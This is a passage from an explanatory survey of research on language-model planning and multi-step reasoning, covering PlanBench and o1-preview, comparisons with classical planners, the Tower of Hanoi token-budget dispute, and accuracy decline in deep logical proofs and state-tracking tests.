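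GPT-4 had to write these plans without working out the situation after each action, so more written reasoning might have helped. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) found that example chains of thought helped only on problems close to the examples. The gains did not carry over reliably to larger problems, and the models did not learn a general procedure. Dziri and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they put multiplication scratchpads in the prompt.

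By September 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had raised the best score on the plain tasks to 62.6%, but no ordinary language model had reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld.

### o1-preview in September 2024

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview on the same 600 tasks within about a week of the model's release. "LRM" stands for "large reasoning model", the paper's term for o1. The following month, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) added other kinds of task, including Logistics, in which trucks and planes deliver packages, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes to marked squares.

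| Test | Number of problems | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 600 | 97.8% |
| The same, misleading words | 600 | 52.8% |
| The same, random strings | 600 | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 200 | 94% |
| Logistics, random strings | 200 | 52% |
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | 110 | 23.6% |
| Sokoban, up to 4 boxes | 55 | 12.7% |

The scores on the disguised tasks were more surprising because earlier models had solved almost none of them. The researchers made the random strings for this test, so the strings could not have been in o1-preview's training data. But the model did much worse with them than with plain words, which suggests that it still relied on familiar vocabulary.

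The longer Blocksworld tasks need at least 20 actions, and most of those that o1-preview solved needed fewer than 28. Unlike GPT-4, o1-preview lost accuracy as plans grew longer. However, the prompts for the longer tasks used PDDL instead of English, so length may not account for the whole drop. Valmeekam and colleagues also noticed that the number of reasoning tokens levelled off on harder problems. They suspected that OpenAI had capped it and that the cap was lowering the scores.

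One of the failed plans was close to right. It rearranges a tower of six blocks in 22 actions, but the fourth action is impossible because it puts block B on block C while block E is still on C. Replacing the fourth, fifth and sixth actions with "put down B" makes the rest of the plan work as written. The repaired plan has 20 actions, the fewest possible. A single example may not be typical, but this failure looks like a slip by a model that had a sound overall plan.

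o1-preview did badly when no plan existed. The researchers took 100 of the short tasks and added an impossible requirement, such as having C on D and D on C at the same time. The model recognised 27% of them as unsolvable. For 54% it supplied a full plan, which could not be correct, and for the rest it returned an empty answer. In one case it justified its plan by explaining that a condition had been true at some point along the way and should therefore count. With random strings, it also dismissed 11.5% of the solvable tasks as impossible.

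The o1-preview model was also expensive, at $42.12 per hundred problems compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a free planning program, solved all 600 tasks on a personal computer in well under a second each, while o1-preview averaged 40 seconds on the plain tasks.

The group then ran o1-preview in its loop with an outside checker. On the longer Blocksworld tasks, accuracy rose from 23.6% to 98.2% within seven rounds. Retrying alone would produce some of that gain, but seven independent attempts with an average success rate of 23.6% would solve at most about 85% of the tasks, and fewer if some tasks are harder than others. The model therefore seems to have used the checker's feedback. Since catching errors raised accuracy so much, the failures on these tasks came largely from unreliable steps, although each new round also gave the model more tokens to reason with.

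A checker adds little if the model rarely produces anything close to a solution. The smaller o1-mini solved 0.9% of the same tasks alone and 10% with the checker. In Sokoban, the share of puzzles o1-preview solved rose from 12.7% to 43.6%, so more than half were still unsolved after seven rounds.

### The comparison with classical planners

By then, PlanBench's main set had become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp used much harder tasks. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains, or types of task, from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench's short tasks, and some plans in the new set run to more than 1,000 actions.

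Each model received the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains, and a short list of common mistakes to avoid. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not write a search program or call a planner. VAL checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners, programs that search systematically through possible sequences of actions. Each had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. The best of them, Scorpion Maidu, had won the competition's satisficing track.

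The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45. In the disguised versions, random strings replace all the names.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children, some with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
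| Miconic (an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (package delivery) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total out of 360** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

The other two planners, DecStar and LAMA, solved 227 and 204 tasks. Among the older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20, all with undisguised names. DeepSeek-R1 solved 157 tasks with undisguised names and 93 with disguised ones.

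Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu is only 11 tasks and depends on the choice of domains. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. Running all three classical planners on each task would solve at least 253, because different planners do best in different domains. Chance also affects the scores. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks when random strings replaced the meaningful names, a change that is unlikely to have helped. The paper uses "rival" in its title and "outperform" in its text, and "rival" describes the result better.

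The gap between model generations is far too large for such doubts to matter. GPT-4.1 solved none of the disguised tasks, while GPT-5 solved 152. The group's main evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning had come from disguising tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks without the disguise and only 14 fewer with it.

### A plan with 1,729 actions

GPT-5 produced the longest valid plan, which solved a Miconic task in 1,729 actions. With 99% accuracy per action and no corrections, a plan of that length would be correct about once in 35 million attempts. GPT-5 must therefore have made mistakes on far fewer than 1% of actions, or corrected them before it wrote its answer.

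A long plan doesn't necessarily require deep reasoning, though. An elevator can carry its passengers one at a time, dropping each one off before picking up the next. Each trip depends on the one before it only for the elevator's starting position. The plan is evidence that a model can reliably follow a routine for a very long time.

Blocksworld is similar. Corrêa and colleagues could read Gemini's reasoning, which often followed a well-known method of putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. This method always works and needs almost no search, because every move can be reversed. Shorter plans exist, but they earned no extra credit in the test.

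Sokoban has no such recipe. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the solver has to foresee this. Valmeekam and colleagues note that deciding whether a Blocksworld task has a plan takes only polynomial time, which puts it in the class P described earlier. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 each solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks. The classical planners solved only between 17 and 22, so the low scores partly reflect how hard these puzzles are.

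The language models' weakness is clearer in Rovers, where Gemini solved 16 tasks and GPT-5 solved 14, while the three planners solved between 28 and 34. These tasks involve up to 29 vehicles that have to collect samples, take pictures and send back data, and the plans can exceed 1,000 actions. Corrêa and colleagues don't establish why the models fell behind. Gemini reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on some disguised tasks, so token limits may explain part of the shortfall in the study. The same explanation came up in a 2025 dispute over long puzzles.

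### Recognising a domain behind random strings

Replacing every name with a random string did not always hide the domain from Gemini. Its visible reasoning showed that it often worked it out from the structure of the rules. For instance, it identified Sokoban from the way objects moved on a grid. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never recognised Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

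When the tasks were disguised, the model's total fell by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it didn't. It could have recalled a method from its training for the recognised domains, but if its success depended on this, it should have lost many more tasks in the other four. Recognition therefore can't explain most of the disguised score.

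The models could not have memorised plans for the new tasks, but they may have learned methods for solving them, since all eight domains come from a 2023 competition and the newest models came out in 2025 and 2026. A model might have learned how to solve Spanner tasks in general, even if it cannot name the domain when random strings replace the original words. Domains invented after a model's training ended would be a stronger test.

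### Do the results contradict the 2024 position?

Whether the claims were borne out depends partly on what counts as a language model. Valmeekam and colleagues treated o1 as a fundamentally different kind of system, one that combines a language model with approximate reasoning learned through reinforcement learning. If reasoning models don't count, the claims hold up rather well. GPT-4.1, the newest model in the comparison without that training, failed on 94% of the plain tasks and all of the disguised ones.

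But the group had also doubted that models which write one token at a time could do this kind of deliberate reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, whose published design is a transformer that works this way, solved 93 disguised tasks with no outside help, so writing one token at a time was not what stopped earlier models from planning.

The advice to use an outside checker has held up better. A language model may return an invalid plan without warning, whereas a classical planner that can't solve a task runs out of time or memory and returns nothing. Corrêa and colleagues needed the validator VAL to filter out the invalid plans. They counted only valid plans, so their comparison doesn't show whether newer models are better than o1-preview at recognising an impossible task. It also left out optimal planning, where they think classical planners keep a decisive advantage.

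The classical programs also still need much less computing power. They ran on one processor core and typically finished in seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory to run. For a task already written in PDDL, a classical planner remains the sensible first choice. Language models are more useful when the task is described only in ordinary language, because they can either solve it directly or translate it into PDDL for a planner.

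## Is failure on long puzzles a lack of reasoning or a shortage of tokens?

In the best-known case, the Tower of Hanoi, a shortage of tokens explains little. Reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, although their token allowance had room for the twelve-disk solution. Many of the failures look like mistakes in carrying out a procedure that the models could state correctly, so failing the puzzle doesn't mean they couldn't reason.

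In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple extended the idea of a depth ceiling to reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They reported that the models' accuracy collapses completely beyond a certain complexity, and suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

### Apple's four puzzles

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed | Where accuracy collapsed |
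|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 | From 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forward | (N + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across a river; no actor may be with another agent unless their own is there | 11 for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
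| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks using three stacks | Grows roughly in proportion to N | Complete by 30 blocks |

The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They gave the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per answer and collected 25 answers at each puzzle size. A program checked every move. It accepted any valid solution, not only the shortest, but one illegal move made the answer wrong.

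On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. In one two-disk puzzle, Claude found the three correct moves and then repeated the solution six times while checking it. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds failed on large ones.

The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the point where their accuracy collapsed, even though most of their token allowance was unused. The drop was largest in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that extra reasoning can help only up to a point.

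"The Illusion of Thinking" also tested two of the puzzles with an algorithm in the prompt, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same sizes. Following a given procedure should be easier than finding one, so the paper concludes that the models have trouble executing logical steps. The Hanoi result supports this, because the supplied recursive algorithm determines every move. But the Checker Jumping algorithm still requires the model to search for the solution, by trying each possible move and backtracking after a dead end.

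### How many disks fit into 64,000 tokens?

Moving N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, because the solver must move the smaller N − 1 disks out of the way, move the largest one, and then move the others on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. At about ten tokens per move, the final answer alone needs:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Share of a 64,000-token allowance |
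|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

Thirteen disks are impossible under this allowance. Reasoning before the answer also uses tokens, and the prompt told the models to include a complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution. A model that wrote the list once in its reasoning and again in its answer could manage eleven disks but not twelve. But with eight disks, there is room for 25 complete lists.

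The collapse also looks more abrupt than it is, because the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time. A constant error rate of about one in 150 moves would produce that score. The same rate would give 43% accuracy with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. Shojaee and colleagues reported that R1 collapsed at nine disks, but a small, constant error rate would produce that collapse without any sudden loss of ability.

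### Did the models stop early?

Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, wrote that researchers can enlarge the puzzles until even reasoning models run out of output tokens. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) made the same objection in detail. According to The Decoder, Lawsen had Claude write most of this reply as a joke, and it contained many mistakes. But many people treated it as a serious rebuttal, and some of its points are sound.

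Lawsen first assumed that the models rewrote the whole list of moves after every step. That would take about 5 × (2^N)² tokens for N disks, or 20,480 for six and 81,920 for seven, so the models would hit the token limit almost exactly where their accuracy fell. After readers pointed out that the models don't write this way, Lawsen corrected the calculation and acknowledged that accuracy collapses well before the models reach that limit.

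In the revised reply, Lawsen argues that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write, and quotes an answer from someone else's replication that broke off with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A model that stops for this reason leaves a correct but incomplete list of moves. Shojaee and colleagues responded that the models made wrong moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255, and with ten disks, within about the first 100 out of 1,023. They also removed puzzles with more than twelve disks from their revised paper.

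A tendency to keep answers short could still contribute to these failures if it leads a model to check fewer moves. Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks, but got past move 100 with ten. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest twelve-disk solution are the same as the shortest ten-disk solution, so the early moves were no harder. If the difference wasn't due to chance, the model made errors more often because the puzzle looked bigger, and reduced effort could be the reason.

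Shojaee and colleagues also tried to rule out random sampling as the cause. They ran R1 at temperature zero, which always picks the most probable token, and it still collapsed at eight disks. But the model can still make mistakes at this setting. Repeated answers also become nearly identical, so one wrong move can reduce the score at that puzzle size from 100% to zero. The test therefore doesn't rule out accumulating errors.

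### River crossings with no solution

The River Crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. In the first version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple included such puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure. They later limited the test to fewer than six pairs, and replied that the models already failed with three pairs and eleven crossings.

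In one published river-crossing example with only two actor-agent pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed five crossings and wrote that they followed all the rules. An answer that short can't run into a token limit, but it was still wrong. After the third crossing, one actor was on the far bank with the other actor's agent and without their own. The model had misapplied the rule several times in its reasoning before it missed this violation.

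In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles. When the boat held four people, the model reliably solved river-crossing puzzles with up to 100 pairs. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat that held three.

The result with 100 pairs is less impressive than its length suggests. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this gets everyone across. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, and the solution takes 197 crossings. With a boat for three, this routine doesn't work and the solver has to search. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, although Shojaee and colleagues use it as their measure of "compositional depth".

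In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver can work out any move from its number alone. The number 12 is 1100 in binary, and the first 1 from the right is in the third place, so the third-smallest disk moves at move 12. Each disk always moves around the pegs in the same direction, which determines where it goes. A 1,023-move solution therefore doesn't require a reasoning depth of 1,023, although a model that tracks the disks one move at a time does reason to that depth.

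### Writing a program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Writing out all 32,767 moves would take about 328,000 tokens. The models answered in fewer than 5,000 tokens with "very high accuracy", though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable rate.

Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about understanding. They compared a model that writes a program to a student who asks to use software in a test of integration by hand. The objection is fair for a textbook puzzle like this one. But the programs show that the models could state the procedure, so something else must explain their failure to list the moves.

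Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* sides with Apple but concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. Those people may still fully understand the puzzle.

### Replications without the token problem

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, retested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models on the Tower of Hanoi with up to eight disks. Accuracy still collapsed, even though no answer reached the 30,000-token limit.

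The researchers then let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time through a program that displayed the position and blocked illegal moves. This made the results worse. The models often returned to earlier positions and repeated the same moves. The researchers conclude that apparent reasoning largely consists of following the most probable pattern. That is a broad conclusion to draw from single runs on one puzzle, and the results may also depend on how these models handle a long record of moves.

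Dellibarda Varela and colleagues divided the task differently, asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time and running ten trials at each size. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. The researchers take this as evidence that it is limited by weak reasoning as well as by output length. Each reply was short, so the result is good evidence against a token limit. But a mistake in one reply became the starting point for the next, so the model still had to get all 255 moves right for eight disks. Either weak reasoning or accumulating errors could therefore explain the failures.

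*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to separating the two. The test always used ten disks but asked for only the first c moves, so the length of the answer could vary while the puzzle stayed the same. The prompt gave the binary rule described above, and the disks had shuffled labels, so a memorised solution was no help. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and the curve matched a model in which small random errors accumulate. The match doesn't prove that accumulated errors caused the collapse, but they could explain it without any loss of reasoning ability.

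### Later models and the steps they get wrong

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested newer models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. They gave the models an algorithm that included how to identify a good move, which the algorithm in Apple's Checker Jumping prompt did not. They also asked for each step in a separate call that contained only the current position.

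In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at any step, with up to twelve disks. Errors this rare are easy to outvote, which helps explain how Meyerson and colleagues completed more than a million moves. In Checker Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but both models got a few steps wrong more than half the time on large boards. When they failed, they usually chose the right move but wrote down the new position incorrectly. For instance, o4-mini left a red checker out of a long row of identical ones.

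Because voting can't correct such consistent errors, Pushkin and Abbé had the model predict eight steps ahead whenever its answers for the next step disagreed. Some of these predictions began one step earlier. The system discarded any that contradicted moves it had already made, then put the rest to a vote. With 12 checkers of each colour, o4-mini's success rate rose from 16% with ordinary voting to 56%. With 13 of each, it rose from 0% to 76%.

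GPT-5.2 solved 80% of the puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves, whereas the models Apple tested collapsed at 24 moves. The two results aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5.2 was given the strategy and an outside program managed every step. Each solution also used an estimated 43.5 million tokens, about 135,000 per move.

The hard steps differed from model to model, so they can't reflect a limit that all transformers share. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers or board positions to prevent the copying errors, but they didn't test this.

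Newer models have also improved at planning tasks in general, as Corrêa and colleagues found when they compared them with classical planners.

### Do extra tokens help on harder problems?

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft compared nine models on eight kinds of task, from competition mathematics to scheduling meetings and finding the shortest route through a set of points. They found that models trained to reason at length did better on every kind of task, but their advantage shrank as the problems got harder.

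Longer answers weren't necessarily more accurate. On the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had average scores within three percentage points of each other, although R1 used at least five times as many tokens. Within a single model, a longer answer was sometimes a sign that the model was struggling. Models tend to write more on problems that are hard for them, so the extra tokens may not have caused the failures.

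The researchers then sampled several answers to each problem and counted it as solved if any of them was correct. This simulates a perfect checker that picks out a correct answer whenever there is one. Accuracy rose for every model, including the reasoning models, and continued to rise with up to 50 times as many attempts, though less on the hardest problems. The models could therefore solve some problems that they usually got wrong. On those problems, they had enough room to write the right answer but lacked a reliable way to reach or recognise it.

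### How to identify a token-budget limit

The evidence from this dispute suggests five checks.

1. Confirm that the problem has a solution, and calculate how many tokens the shortest acceptable answer needs. This check rules out thirteen or more disks at 64,000 tokens, and six or more pairs with a boat for three.

2. Look at how the failed answers end. An answer that stops at the limit, or stops early after only correct moves, suggests a problem with length. Most of the failures that Shojaee and colleagues describe contain a wrong move long before the end.

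3. Change only the allowance. If tokens are the limit, doubling the allowance should add about one disk to the largest solvable Hanoi puzzle. None of these studies varied the allowance for the same model and puzzle, but Su and colleagues saw a similar collapse with less than half of Apple's allowance. It also helps to reserve some tokens for the answer. In one experiment in *The Coupling Tax* (2026), a model with 512 tokens scored 56.0% with or without 256 of them reserved, so cut-off answers weren't the problem. The reasoning itself may still have been too short. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that extra reasoning stopped helping after 256 tokens on GSM8K, while many attempts at AIME problems never reached an answer. The highest limit in that study was 10,000 tokens, so some of those attempts might have succeeded with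 more.

4. Keep the puzzle the same and divide the answer among several calls. If the output limit is the only obstacle, the failures should disappear. They didn't for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

5. Ask for each step many times. If errors vary and voting removes them, the limit is one of reliability. If the model makes the same error every time, it has failed to learn that step, or the prompt presents it badly.

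By these checks, the Tower of Hanoi failures below twelve disks mainly reflect a reliability limit. Checker Jumping also contains steps that some models consistently get wrong, and voting can't fix those. The River Crossing failures with two or three pairs are the strongest evidence for Apple's view, because the answers are short and the model misapplied a simple rule, but they were observed in particular models from early 2025. A forward-pass limit doesn't explain the collapse because the models could write out their steps, and an in-principle limit doesn't explain it because later transformers solved much larger versions of some of these puzzles with the right help.

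## On which tasks does accuracy still fall with depth?

Accuracy still falls with depth when models check large logical proofs, track a state exactly through many changes, or find a path through a big network. Even GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, got only 67% of logic problems right at a depth of 20, where guessing would give 50%. However, in most of these tests the deeper problems are also larger, and several tests used models that were already old. None of them establishes a limit of the transformer architecture.

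### Choosing the next step in a proof

In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2023), Abulhair Saparov and He He tested models on artificial proofs of up to five steps. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which Saparov co-wrote, reports that those models were good at single deductions but failed to plan whole proofs when several next steps were possible.

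A problem from the later study illustrates the difficulty. It uses invented words, so outside knowledge is no help:

- Anyone who is inesam is appddi.
- Anyone who is appddi is moeodf.
- Anyone who is inesam is imuack.
- Anyone who is imuack is detmi.

In one example, the model is told that Fae is inesam and must take the next step towards proving that Fae is detmi. It can validly conclude that Fae is appddi, but that leads only to Fae being moeodf, not detmi. The useful step is to conclude that Fae is imuack, which the model can only tell by looking two steps ahead. Rameshkumar and colleagues call this distance the lookahead. They measure it by searching outwards from the start along every branch at once and counting the rounds needed before the right first step is clear.

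Older tests of this kind had become easy for reasoning models. On one set of path-finding problems, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 96%, but the problems had an average lookahead below two. Rameshkumar and colleagues built 2,220 new problems with lookaheads of up to 800. Both reasoning models and ordinary ones dropped abruptly in accuracy once the problems were complex enough.

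The models also failed on long chains with no branches, where they only had to find the next link each time, so difficulty in choosing can't be the whole explanation. As in the Tower of Hanoi, a constant error rate could make the drop look abrupt. At 1% per link, accuracy would fall from 82% on 20-link chains to 0.03% on 800-link chains. The results are therefore consistent with a reliability limit, although longer chains also make the prompts longer, which might contribute to the drop. The newest model in the study was o3, from April 2025, and the researchers could afford to run it on only a few of the problems.

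Logic-grid puzzles, on which GPT-4 failed in 2023, also require choices between possible steps. *ZebraLogic* (2025) tested larger ones and measured their size by the number of ways to fill in the table. Accuracy fell sharply beyond 10 million possibilities, according to *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026). Five values can go into five houses in 120 orders, so a puzzle with five houses and four attributes has 120⁴, or about 207 million, possibilities. One with four houses and five attributes has about 8 million. This number measures how much a solver might have to search, which is not the same as depth, because a single good clue can rule out most of the possibilities at once.

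By 2026 the strongest models had become better at planning proofs than at carrying them out. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on writing, checking and completing proofs in a simple formal language. The researchers used a program to find the first real mistake in each written proof. The best models often had a sound strategy but made errors in individual steps. They also wrote deductions that they rejected when asked about them separately, which points to a reliability limit.

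On one proof-writing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% and GPT-4.1 scored 35%. On a harder one, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%, and no model solved the hardest tasks. Arkoudas and Batzoglou rule out token limits as the cause because the problems and proofs take up only a few pages. This rules out a limit on the length of the answer, but finding a short proof can still take a long search.

### Proofs with thousands of conditions

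The clearest evidence about recent models comes from Al-Negheimish and colleagues. They asked models whether a statement follows from the facts and rules that make up a program written in Prolog.

One example question is whether Alice may use a company's HR portal. She may if she has approval and has completed security training. Approval requires the system to be authorised and the employee to be verified. Verification requires a background check, which requires a confirmed identity. The longest chain of reasoning uses four rules, so the depth is 4. To make such a question unprovable, the researchers changed one necessary fact. The equivalent here would be confirming Bob's identity instead of Alice's.

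The full test has 2,400 questions with depths from 0 to 22, half of them provable. The researchers tested eight reasoning models, all released between February and April 2026, with reasoning effort set to high where possible:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7
- DeepSeek-V4-Pro
- Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6
- Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-4B

All eight models were nearly perfect on shallow questions, so they evidently interpreted the task correctly. Beyond depth 10, the accuracy of most models fell toward 50%, the score expected from guessing. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 until depth 12, but its accuracy fell sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was close to 50% at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16.

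A rule usually has two or more conditions, each of which may have its own rule, so a proof of depth 10 can branch into many steps. The table shows how quickly the work grows with depth. Its last two columns give the share of provable questions that a model would get right if it misjudged conditions at a constant rate and rejected the statement after any mistake.

| Depth | Typical prompt, in tokens | Conditions to establish | Correct at 1 error in 330 | Correct at 1 error in 6,000 |
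|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 351 | 21 | 94% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 229 | 50% | 96% |
| 16 | 17,059 | 1,557 | 1% | 77% |
| 20 | 45,870 | 4,255 | practically none | 49% |
| 22 | 62,071 | 5,604 | practically none | 39% |

The first error rate roughly reproduces the weaker models' collapse after depth 10, and the second roughly reproduces GPT-5.5's later decline. The drop looks sudden because the number of conditions grows nearly sevenfold between depths 10 and 16. The drop doesn't mean models can't reason through more than ten dependent steps.

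### Why the models answered "unprovable"

As the questions got deeper, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-5.5 increasingly answered "unprovable" whether or not that was true. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements. Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models were in effect giving up.

Ordinary mistakes would produce the same bias. A proof needs every condition to hold, so overlooking one fact among thousands is enough to make a provable statement look unprovable. The same mistake on an unprovable statement still gives the right answer. GPT-5.5's explanations fit this account. At depth 22 it correctly rejected 84 unprovable statements, but named the missing fact in only 34 cases. In another 21, it said something was missing that the program did support.

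The token cap directly explains only some of the failures. The cap was 64,000 output tokens, or 82,000 for the Qwen models. The two Qwen3.5 models often ran out of tokens before answering, even at depth 10. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth. At depth 22, that is fewer than four tokens per condition, so they can't have written out the whole proof. They may have tried to check many conditions within a forward pass, or skipped some. Writing out every condition at ten tokens each would take about 56,000 tokens, which leaves little room under the cap for checking. The paper acknowledges that a larger allowance might raise accuracy.

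Depth and prompt length rose together in the main test, so the researchers ran a second test to separate them. They wrote 50 programs of about 2,600 tokens and asked four of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the three Qwen models, questions of different depths about each program. Average accuracy fell from 86% at depth 0 to 68% at depth 10, so deeper questions were harder even when the prompt stayed the same length. Longer text alone also lowered accuracy. Depth-0 questions only require finding a single fact, and the models answered 99% of them correctly in the main test's short prompts, compared with 86% in the longer programs. The fall from 86% to 68% isn't due purely to depth, because deeper questions about the same program also involve more conditions.

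### Tracking an exact state

In other tests, a model must follow a list of instructions and keep an exact record of the result. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave models between 5 and 50 instructions in three kinds of task, with 40 trials for each combination of model, task and length.

The first task rearranges the numbers in a three-by-three grid. The second changes the values of seven variables. The third adds alliances and rivalries among ten characters, and the model must work out how two of them stand at the end, given everything the earlier relationships imply. The paper summarises each result as a constant accuracy per step, using the geometric formula from the argument about accumulating errors.

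| Model | Grid | Variables | Alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.9% | 98.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.0% | 95.0% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 92.4% | 95.5% | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.4% | 76.7% | too low to estimate |
| GPT-4o Mini | 68.8% | 63.4% | too low to estimate |

The three strongest models kept 92% to 99% accuracy per step on the first two tasks. On the alliances task, Claude was right 35% of the time after five updates and 5% after ten, and the other models were almost never right after more than five.

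Chapra and colleagues report that the constant-rate formula explains more than 90% of the variation on the first two tasks. Their scores at individual lengths give a less tidy picture:

| Model and task | After 5 steps: predicted, measured | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, variables | 94%, 98% | 77%, 68% | 52%, 55% |
| Claude, grid | 69%, 58% | 23%, 8% | 3%, 10% |
| DeepSeek, variables | 79%, 38% | 40%, 53% | 10%, 13% |

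The formula fits Claude's results with the variables well but fails for DeepSeek, which did worse with 5 instructions than with 20. With only 40 trials, that reversal could be due to chance, but the gap between 79% and 38% is too large for that. Something other than the number of steps must have caused many of the mistakes on short problems.

Unclear instructions are one possible cause of the failures. In the variables task, the seven variables must always hold different digits, but an instruction such as "set A to B plus 3" can give A a digit that another variable already has. Unless the researchers avoided such cases, a model had to break either the instruction or the rule, and 69.5% of the failures in this task were rule violations. In one of their examples of a failure, variables hold 10 and 15, which are not single digits. In the grid task, the printed prompt explains how to rotate the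 grid and shift a row, but not how to swap the corners.

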